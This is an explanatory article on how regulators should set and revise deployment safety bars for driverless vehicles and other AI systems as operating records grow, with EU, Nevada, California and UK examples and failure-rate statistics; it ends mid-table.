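# How deployment performance bars should change as an operational track record builds

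## What a deployment bar is, and which parts a track record can change

A deployment bar is the set of conditions an AI system must meet before it is used where its mistakes can hurt people. A transport regulator usually sets the bar for a driverless taxi, and a health regulator usually sets it for software that reads medical scans. For an AI agent (a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself), often only the company using it decides. These regulators and companies set the bar early, with little or no evidence from real operation, so people tend to ask for changes as soon as that evidence starts to come in.

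Suppose a driverless taxi service passed a strict test and has since run for a year in one city without a serious failure. Its track record is the logged amount of operation, or exposure, together with any failures that occurred in it. The operator now asks for looser conditions, which might include more cars, faster roads, or fewer reports to file. A clean year is good evidence on some of these requests and almost none on others, so a regulator who treats the bar as a single requirement will struggle to answer.

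### The four parts

A deployment bar can be split into four parts. The tolerated failure rate is how often the system may fail per mile, patient or task. The standard of proof is what evidence the operator must provide that the system meets that rate, and how much certainty the evidence must give. The permitted scope is where, when and in what numbers the system may operate. The monitoring requirements are what the operator must record, report and act on once the system is running.

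The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains all four. The manufacturer defines "acceptance criteria", and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as a figure the manufacturer could use at market introduction. The manufacturer then derives validation targets for its safety case from those criteria. It also sets the boundaries of the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system may operate. It must also have a system for reporting on the vehicles in service.

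Nevada's permits mostly limit scope and require monitoring. Tesla applied to run up to 5,000 driverless taxis around Las Vegas in its first twelve months, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026). Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that an interim order of 27 July allowed ten. The order restricted them to the Las Vegas Strip corridor, barred them from roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and gave Tesla five working days to report any crash. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced that its commissioners approved the full 5,000 on 20 August, along with 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari. Any change to an approved operational design domain still needs the Authority's consent.

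Ten cars driving day and night at 45 mph for the 24 days between those two decisions would have covered only about 260,000 miles, so a Las Vegas record can hardly be what persuaded the commissioners to allow 500 times as many cars. By contrast, California's decision the same month concerned an operator with a long record. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reported that Waymo may now expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego.

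A track record can supply evidence of safety that is unavailable at launch. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, pointed out that a developer at launch can show only that the *expected* level of safety is acceptable. The uncertainty around that estimate is uncomfortably large, and only operation at scale reduces it, so the developer needs evidence from deployment to justify deploying in the first place. Koopman and Wagner propose a bar that accepts less confidence at launch in exchange for stricter feedback from the field.

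Fleet caps and geographic fences limit the damage if a system performs worse than expected, so the case for them weakens as a track record reduces uncertainty about its performance. But the record reduces uncertainty only for the conditions it covers. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts from the premise that operating evidence belongs to the context that produced it. A year on 45 mph streets, for example, is weak evidence about motorways. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

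A track record can show that one kind of monitoring report never reveals anything useful and that another deserves more attention. Cutting monitoring requires some care, because monitoring produces the record. An operator who stops logging near misses in year two will have less evidence to support a request in year three.

A track record cannot settle the tolerated rate, because no amount of driving shows how many deaths are acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that people tolerate certain risks when they see enough benefit, and that what counts as tolerable depends on criteria somebody has to define. Suppose a fleet causes serious crashes at half the rate its permit allows. One person concludes that the regulator could demand the lower rate from now on, and another that there is room to relax. The record supports both conclusions equally well,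 so choosing between them requires a value judgment.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several such premises from safety engineering. One rule requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, the good record of the fleet above is a reason to tighten the bar, since it shows that a lower risk is practicable. Another rule requires only that a new system be generally at least as good as what it replaces, and the same record meets that requirement. It also matters who picks the rule. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes definitions in an industry white paper for seeming to give developers "an outsized vote" on what is acceptable. The EU regulation also lets the manufacturer define the criteria, though an approval authority then assesses the case built on them.

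### Loosen, hold or tighten

The argument for loosening a bar is that much of its strictness at launch reflects uncertainty about the system, and a good year of operation removes some of that uncertainty. Keeping conditions after the reason for them has gone can also do harm, if the system is safer than what it replaces and the conditions keep it off the road. The British government used a version of this argument in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which warned that too demanding a standard would delay deployment and its expected safety benefits. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, recalled a report from the research organisation RAND that favoured rapid adoption on similar grounds. He added that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between current and future users.

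This argument supports using fewer precautions while keeping the tolerated rate the same. It doesn't support raising the rate because an operator is now surer that the system meets it. Koopman and Wagner reject a similar argument about launch, that safety goals can be low because later updates will fix the bugs.

People who want to keep the bar fixed argue that fairness requires it, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car loses as much in the car's fifth year of service as in its first. The EU regulation accordingly requires vehicles to be free from unreasonable risk throughout their lifetime. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems in June 2026. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, with continuous monitoring after deployment.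 Britain proposes a similar standard for authorisation, "careful and competent" driving, and ministers must then assess the whole fleet against the safety principles every year.

People who agree that the standard should stay fixed may still disagree about how high to set it. When an earlier British government proposed "competent and careful", 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. A fixed standard can also become outdated. Under the EU text, manufacturers are to take the state of the art into account, so a criterion that was good enough for the first fleet may not be good enough for one submitted for approval ten years later.

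Half of the argument for tightening the bar is arithmetic. The other half is that the public may fairly expect better performance once it is achievable. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which is official guidance on the regulation, states that "it may be good practice to increase the acceptance criteria over time". The wording is ambiguous. Most readers will take it as advice to demand more, but a criterion in the form of a tolerated death rate also "increases" when it gets looser, and the preceding sentence concerns the public's low acceptance of driverless crashes.

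### Rate per mile and total harm

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a year and has two serious crashes per 10 million miles, or about two a year. Some years later, its engineers have halved the rate to one per 10 million miles, but the fleet drives ten times as far. It now has about ten serious crashes a year, five times as many as before, even though it is twice as safe per mile. To keep the total at two, the engineers would have had to cut the rate tenfold, to match the growth in mileage.

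The indicative EU figure also allows more deaths as a fleet grows. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, ten cars that each run ten hours a day would cause one death about every 270 years. At the same rate, 5,000 cars would cause nearly two a year.

Whether this is a reason to tighten the bar depends on what the new miles replace. In a hypothetical case, human drivers in the same city have four serious crashes per 10 million miles and initially drive 90 million miles.

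| | Fleet miles (serious crashes) | Human miles (serious crashes) | All serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million (2) | 90 million (36) | 38 |
| Later, fleet has replaced human drivers | 100 million (10) | 0 | 10 |
| Later, fleet trips come on top | 100 million (10) | 90 million (36) | 46 |

In the replacement case, the fleet's crashes rise fivefold while the city's fall by almost three quarters, so a regulator who capped the fleet's total would keep more dangerous drivers on the road. In the last row, the growth does real harm. Actual cities will fall somewhere in between, so it is worth asking the operator how much traffic the fleet displaces.

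Aviation offers a precedent for tightening a bar as use grows. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate for US commercial flights at 0.3 per million departures, which was low but had been flat for two decades. Traffic was rising, so a flat rate meant more crashes, and Boeing projected that without an improvement an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015. The commission therefore asked the industry, which it called the safest mode of transport, to cut its fatal accident rate fivefold within ten years. The US GAO, Congress's audit office, later estimated that if accident rates did not change, fatal commercial accidents in the country could reach nine a year by 2007, and fatal accidents in general aviation, which includes private flying, could reach 484, up from an average of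 380.

Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65 percent over the ten years, short of the 80 percent the commission wanted. The
same story gives a change from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, which is a fall of somewhat under 60 percent. The episode is a limited model for a deployment bar because the target was a national goal for government and industry. A permit condition that an operator loses its licence for missing is much harsher.

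### Reading a record

All three positions depend on what can be inferred statistically from a track record. The usual starting point is to treat serious failures as rare random events with a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per mile and the system drives m miles, the expected number of failures is λm, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λm).

A system that averages one serious failure per 10 million miles has a 90 percent chance of driving one million miles without one. A system that averages three has a 74 percent chance, so a million miles without a serious failure does little to distinguish them. Over 10 million miles the chances fall to 37 percent and 5 percent, which makes a failure-free record more informative, although even the better system will probably have had a failure by then. At the death rates at issue on public roads, telling two systems apart would take far more miles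 than any test programme covers.

There are two ways to draw a conclusion about the failure rate from such a record. Classical statistics gives an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. After 10 million miles without a failure, the bound is about three failures per 10 million miles, the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have a 5 percent chance of happening. A probability for the true rate has to start from some earlier opinion of the system, and this calculation uses only the miles and the failures. So the bound does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies below it, though people often read it that way.

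Bayesian statistics can give the probability, but the calculation has to start from an opinion formed before the system operated. Suppose the system must be one of the two above, and that design reviews and testing gave a 10 percent chance that it was the worse one. Ten million clean miles reduce that chance to about 1.5 percent. If the starting chance was even, the same miles reduce it to 12 percent. Strigini, who has worked on this problem since the early 1990s, wrote that "confidence after seeing safe operation depends heavily on" the confidence beforehand. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) contains a working version of the method, in which the safety case from before deployment provides the starting probabilities and counts of successes and failures in the field are used to revise them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes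 a similar approach, and gives the further reason that machine learning rules out most established methods of assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

Both calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini conceded that this is normally false, but defended the assumption as a best case, since a claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full was far too optimistic. He also separated the question of how safe past systems have been from the question of whether a new one will be safe. Aviation regulators can see from the statistics that most large airliners have had low accident rates. At certification, they have to judge whether the new type will too, or whether it is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. An operator with a year's record and a new version of its software faces some of both questions.

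A rate also needs to be compared with a benchmark rate, which is the failure rate of whatever the system is measured against, usually human drivers or clinicians. Koopman and Wagner insist that the benchmark come from the same operational design domain. A fleet that keeps to slow city streets should be compared with human drivers on slow city streets, because a national average that includes motorways and country roads could make the fleet look better or worse than it is. The choice of human also matters. The British consultation notes that "average" drivers include the drunk and the distracted, so a system can beat the average and still fall short of a careful driver.

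Crashes and injuries are lagging measures because they confirm a problem only after harm has occurred. Koopman and Wagner want developers to track leading measures as well, especially near misses, and argue that no developer should wait for several fatal crashes to form a trend before acting. Where near misses are much more common than crashes, finding and fixing their causes can raise confidence faster than losses accumulate. The taxi operator that had no crashes in a year may well learn more from its near-miss log than from its crash count. However, the log helps only with failures that give some warning, and a fault that goes straight from normal driving to a fatal crash won't appear in it beforehand.

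## Setting the first bar before there is a field record

A regulator who sets the first bar has test results, simulations and the developer's own analysis, but no record of real operation. Koopman and Wagner describe this problem as circular, because a developer needs evidence from deployment to justify deploying. Traditional safety engineering avoids the problem by treating the first unit as safe enough for a whole production run, with no need to change the design later unless there is a recall. Koopman and Wagner doubt that any feasible amount of testing could support such a claim for a car that relies on machine learning.

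They illustrate the doubt with a hypothetical test campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of real driving. A hazard that comes up once per 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recorded data. If 50 different hazards were that rare, about 18 would be missing, and the car would encounter one of them roughly every 5.5 million miles. If one encounter in ten caused a death, the car would kill someone about every 55 million miles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US average for human drivers at one death per 74 million miles. So the car would be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced, even though the 10 million miles of real driving could easily have passed without a death.

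A driving test doesn't help much either. An examiner can pass a human learner after a short drive because licensing also relies on a minimum age, supervised practice and long experience of how people's judgement matures, but nobody has comparable experience with software.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner call their proposal "positive trust balance". The name plays on "positive risk balance", a German ethics commission's condition that driverless cars do less harm than human drivers. Under the proposal, a developer may launch on an evidence-based expectation of safety but must do four things in return.

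- **Validation.** The developer carries out as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is reasonably practicable.
- **Engineering rigour.** Conventional software follows the established safety standards, and the machine-learning parts avoid known bad practice, such as training a system on the data meant for validating it.
- **Feedback.** The developer monitors operation closely, and fixes problems before crashes form a trend.
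- **Safety culture.** Managers don't set low goals in the hope of later updates, or use the immaturity of machine-learning standards as an excuse for ignoring older ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed a comparable trade for medical AI, with less evidence before launch in exchange for more afterwards.

This makes a launch decision possible, but only because somebody accepts the risk that the car is worse than expected. Koopman and Wagner don't estimate how likely that is. "Practicable" is also open to interpretation when the limit on testing is economic, since a developer with less money could stop sooner and still claim to have done all the testing that was practicable. A regulator can check test reports before launch, but has to take the other half of the bargain, a promise of good feedback and a healthy culture, partly on trust.

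Feedback limits the harm only if someone acts on it before the fleet grows large. Koopman and Wagner allow small pilot deployments, but only after someone has decided that the car is probably safe enough. A regulator who adopts their approach would therefore be wise to add a cap on the size of the first fleet and the legal power to shrink or stop it.

### The case for a modest first bar

In RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how many people would die while regulators wait for safer driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled 500 scenarios, varying how fast people adopt driverless cars, how fast those cars improve, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

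The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in every combination explored in the long term, according to the extracts in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) details two of the scenarios.

| | Launch early | Wait |
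|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average human driver | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become nearly perfect (about 90 percent safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year the cars reach 80 percent of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap of about half a million lives arises mostly because safer cars go on sale 20 years earlier in the first scenario. During those years they spread, and the miles they drive help developers improve them.

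RAND describes the model as a simple one that calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about adoption and improvement, so these figures are not forecasts. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### What the lives-saved argument depends on

Most of the benefit in the early-launch scenario comes from improvement after launch. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 80 percent of miles and were only 10 percent safer than people, they would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. If they were 90 percent safer, they would prevent nearly 27,000. Almost nine tenths of that annual gain therefore depends on progress that nobody can demonstrate at launch.

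The number of extra deaths under a strict bar then depends on how far that progress requires public deployment. If developers could reach the same safety almost as quickly with simulators and small supervised fleets, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths than the table suggests. If they could never reach it that way, a strict bar would keep the cars off the road permanently, and there would be more extra deaths than the table suggests.

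As Koopman and Wagner point out, the model also treats the cars' safety at launch as known. A regulator has only an estimate, and when the margin is 10 percent, the error in that estimate matters more than the margin. Take a fleet that covers 1 percent of US miles, where human drivers would cause about 370 deaths a year. If the cars are 10 percent safer, they prevent 37 of those deaths. If they are twice as dangerous as human drivers, they cause another 370 deaths. A 10 percent chance of the bad case is enough to cancel the expected gain for that year. Kalra and Groves were aware of this problem. RAND noted that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car had reached a given safety threshold, and Kalra called this the question still to answer.

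Even the meaning of "10 percent safer" depends on the comparison. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous, so a careless choice of benchmark could create or erase a 10 percent advantage. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average old car even if its driving software makes it more dangerous than it would be with a person at the wheel. They cite an estimate that early adopters of one automated driving feature had 11 percent more crashes with the feature on than off, though their vehicles still did much better than the national fleet. A regulator can account for this by comparing the software with a human driver in an equally well-equipped car.

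### Public trust and people who did not choose the risk

Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She therefore did not conclude from the model that regulators should approve any car that beats the average, and thought the right bar was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into…* (O'Malley, 2026) gives a recent example of how quickly opinion can change. A Waymo taxi hit a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London on 27 June 2026, and after a bystander's photograph appeared online, many people took the crash as conclusive proof that driverless cars are dangerous.

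One collision is almost no evidence of a failure rate, and no realistic bar would rule out such a crash. But a regulator who ignores public reaction may lose the later benefits that the case for early launch depends on. The public may want a much larger margin than 10 percent. Koopman and Widen cite research from 2018 in which people found a driverless car tolerable if it was four or five times as safe as a human driver, and broadly acceptable only if it was a hundred times as safe.

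A separate reply is that regulators move risk from future road users to present ones when they admit a car that is, or may well be, worse than a human driver so that experience with it will make later cars safer. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, and ask how heavily anyone should discount benefits that arrive decades later or perhaps never. Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, cannot avoid the risk by choosing a different taxi.

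Risk can also shift from one group of road users to another. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings, killed by cars speeding through red lights. He expects the public would reject this outcome despite the lives saved, and he thinks the public would be right.

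Kalra asked whether society should let self-driving cars onto the road when they drive like teenagers. Koopman answers that people put up with teenage drivers because they are a small part of traffic, they soon grow up, and everyone else compensates for their mistakes. A city full of cars that all drove like 18-year-olds would have none of those protections.

Koopman's alternative is a bar with several conditions, all of which a car must meet. It must cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, it must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and it must obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. This leaves room for early launch, since a car that is modestly better for everyone would pass. But the condition about groups is harder to check than the overall rate of harm, because each group accounts for only a fraction of an already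 small number of crashes. At launch a regulator would have to rely on targeted tests, for example with child-sized pedestrians or wheelchair users.

### Doubt about the safety argument itself

The failure rate in a developer's safety case is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an official assessment can occasionally be wrong. They propose that assessors include that possibility in the calculation. If an assessor has confidence p in the claimed failure probability q₁, and thinks the probability could be as high as q₂ if the claim is wrong, then the expected probability of failure on the next use is at most

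p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂.

Suppose a developer claims a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per trip. The regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the claim is right and a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Weighted by those chances, the claimed figure adds 0.00000009 to the expected failure probability and the worse figure adds 0.001, for a total of about 1 in 1,000. That is about 10,000 times the claimed probability, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong.

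| Safety case | Expected failure probability per trip |
|---|---|
| Claim of 1 in 10 million, 90 percent credible, 1 in 100 if wrong | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Same, but the claim is 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Same as the first row, but 99 percent credible | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Same as the first row, but 1 in 10,000 if wrong | About 1 in 100,000 |

A regulator gains nothing here by demanding a more impressive claim that is no more credible. Independent review helps because it can make the claim more credible. Limiting how bad the system could be if the claim is false also helps, for example through a low speed limit or a separate emergency braking system.

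The 1 in 1,000 failure rate is an average over two possibilities, which is also why a cap on the first fleet is so useful. Most likely the taxis almost never fail, but there is a 10 percent chance that they fail on one trip in a hundred. In that case, ten taxis each making 20 trips a day would have about two failures on the first day, and 5,000 taxis would have about a thousand. Either fleet would expose the mistake almost at once, but the larger one would do 500 times as much harm.

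Operation without accidents reduces the doubt only gradually, as Bishop and colleagues show. An assessor who starts with 80 percent confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before accepting even 1 in 10,000 as the expected probability. A run of that length practically rules out a system that fails once in 100 uses, but a system that fails once in 1,000 would still have a 37 percent chance of completing it without an accident.

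The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the confidence and the worst case. An assessor who insists that a faulty system might fail every time can block almost anything. Bishop and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies study how often past safety claims in their industry proved wrong, and by how much. Their impression is that carefully argued claims, when wrong, are usually not very dangerously wrong, which would favour allowing deployment under a strict initial bar over refusing it outright.

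### California's phased permits

California has turned several of these precautions into law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April, under which a manufacturer moves from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to commercial deployment. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

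According to the law firm Covington, a heavy truck needs at least a million test miles before driverless deployment, 200,000 of them in California. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. This review is a change, because for nearly a decade federal regulators had only encouraged voluntary safety reports, which they neither approved nor commented on.

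The mileage is the least demanding part. A light vehicle's 100,000 miles are less than one seven-hundredth of the distance that US drivers cover per death, so they can reveal a system that drives badly but provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Approval depends mostly on the safety case and the DMV's judgement of it. To grant a deployment permit, the department must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, which the rules don't define. That gives officials room to consider novel problems, but a manufacturer can't know in advance what level of safety will be enough.

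After launch, the DMV may restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather, and manufacturers must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. These powers fill much of the gap in positive trust balance, since the department doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. However, the rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters have vowed to take legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

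### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain starts from a standard of driving and sets no minimum mileage. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make roads safer overall, and to have automated vehicles either match careful and competent human drivers on safety or exceed them. In the draft principles of June 2026, ministers chose an equivalent level and described it as a minimum. *Automated vehicles*, the consultation on the draft, gives two main reasons for not going higher, besides the fear of delay: nobody has defined a higher standard, and the UN rules use the same one as the draft. It also cites DG Cities research that found a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

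The draft contains no numerical target either. The government argues that British pilots will be too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform an authorisation. Assessors will instead look at driving behaviour under ten principles, including anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Under one principle, developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which addresses part of Koopman's objection to overall rates.

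Behaviour is easier to test than a death rate, and most people already think of good driving in terms of behaviour. But participants in government workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines the phrase more firmly, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British approach rests on the assumption that vehicles that behave well in assessment will also have good outcomes on the road. This is plausible for everyday driving but much less certain for hazards too rare to appear in any test.

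| | California | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No "unreasonable risk" | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers |
| Failure rate in the standard | None | None |
| Evidence before launch | Minimum mileage in two testing phases, and a safety case | Type approval, which includes a safety case, and behaviour judged against ten principles |
| After launch | Regular data reports; the DMV can restrict the fleet | Data monitoring with possible sanctions, and an annual government report |
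| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted, with some provisions still to take effect | Draft principles |

According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament must still approve the final text. MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that monitoring would continue once the vehicles are on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A car that met the standard when authorised could fall below it if a sensor were later fitted badly.

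Ministers expect the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027, according to an answer to MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). Until then, companies can gather evidence through trials and small pilots. O'Malley wrote in October, in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (2026), that Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were testing in London, and that Wayve had begun carrying passengers in September with a safety driver on board.

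## Calculating what a run without serious failures shows

A light vehicle has to complete 50,000 miles in each of California's testing phases. Finishing a phase without a crash rules out very high crash rates, though not all rates above zero, because a vehicle that crashed often would almost certainly have crashed at least once over that distance.

### The 3/n rule

The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the failure rate λ at which the chance of n miles without a failure, e^(−λn), is 5 percent. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so

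upper bound ≈ 3/n.

The rule works for any kind of exposure. If a diagnostic tool handles 3,000 patients without a serious error, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors is one per 1,000 patients.

The 3 assumes 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent it becomes 4.6, and at 50 percent only 0.7. *Driving to Safety*, an April 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50 percent for vehicle components. A company using 50 percent needs less than a quarter of the miles required at 95 percent to claim the same maximum failure rate, so it is worth checking which level a safety case uses.

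For 50,000 miles without a crash, the bound is 60 crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for US drivers at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or about 3.8 including an allowance for unreported crashes. A test phase without a crash is compatible with a crash rate more than 30 times the reported human rate. A car that crashed at ten times the reported human rate would have a 39 percent chance of finishing the phase without a crash. Driving the 500,000 miles that the California DMV requires of heavy vehicles without a crash would lower the bound to 6 per million, about three times the reported human rate.

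### Three questions about road deaths

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. Kalra and Paddock ask how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assume a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

*Driving to Safety* first considers a fleet that never kills anyone. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles, a figure found by solving the 3/n rule for n. This would take the report's 100 cars 12.5 years.

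A real fleet will eventually have deaths, so Kalra and Paddock next ask how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. The precision depends on the number of deaths. With x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error on the count is roughly 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing that share to 0.2 takes (1.96/0.2)² deaths, which is 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have 96 deaths in about 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

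Kalra and Paddock's last question is how many miles it would take to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers if its true death rate is 20 percent lower. People cite two answers, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, which differ in statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real improvement. After 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20 percent safer has only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles. Both figures appear in the RAND report and in the journal version, published later in 2016 in *Transportation Research Part A*, but the summary table in each uses 11 billion. That is the better figure to quote, because few people would want to fund a test that a safer fleet fails half the time.

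The formula behind the 11 billion is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent and the 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99, and the test has to tell those two numbers apart despite the random variation in each. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A fleet that is only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles.

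The formula becomes unreliable when the safety improvement is large. For a fleet that is 90 percent safer, it gives about 70 million miles, a quarter of what the 3/n rule requires for a fleet with no deaths. The 3/n rule is the one to trust, because the formula approximates the count of deaths with a bell curve, which works for dozens of deaths but not for one or two.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, makes this criticism of RAND and of similar models from Mobileye and Volvo. Young, a driving-safety consultant, uses an exact method for zero to ten fatal crashes and concludes that validation typically takes only millions of miles, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are already so safe. Much of the gap between Young's estimate and RAND's arises because Young's target is a fleet with almost no fatal crashes, whereas RAND's billions apply to a fleet only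 slightly better than people. Young's method lowers the 3 in 3/n to about 2.3, so a fleet without a death would still need about 210 million miles to show that it beats the US average.

The human benchmark also changes. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety agency, estimates 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, so RAND's figure is still close to current. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate held for a full year, the 275 million miles would rise to about 303 million. At the rate Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, it would be about 220 million.

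A stricter benchmark than the average driver has a larger effect on the mileage required. If sober and attentive drivers had half the average death rate, a fleet would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it matches them.

### Records with one or two deaths

If a death occurs partway through, the miles already driven still count. The bound is still the failure rate at which a record this good would be only 5 percent likely, but the record now includes one death, so the calculation uses the chance of one death or fewer. If m is the expected number of deaths, the equation for one death is e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. For two deaths it is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, which gives m = 6.30. Dividing m by the human death rate per mile gives the miles required.

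| Deaths in the record | Upper bound | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million | Chance of passing if twice as safe as human drivers | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million | 22 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million | 31 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million | 39 percent | 97 percent |

Each death adds roughly 150 million miles to the requirement, well over the 92 million that human drivers cover per death.

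The last two columns matter to anyone who writes such a test into a permit. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has about a 78 percent chance of failing the version that allows no deaths, because even at that level of safety one or two deaths are expected in 275 million miles. A regulator who wants to avoid rejecting good systems would do better to allow a death or two and require more driving. The number of deaths allowed and the miles required need to be fixed in advance, because an operator who can keep driving after a bad result until the figures look right has more than a 5 percent chance of passing with a system that should fail.

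### Injuries and crashes as stand-ins for deaths

All these mileages shrink if the regulator looks at a commoner outcome. The statistics depend on the number of failures, so an outcome that happens 70 times as often needs about one seventieth of the driving. Kalra and Paddock repeat their three calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes:

| | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
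|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
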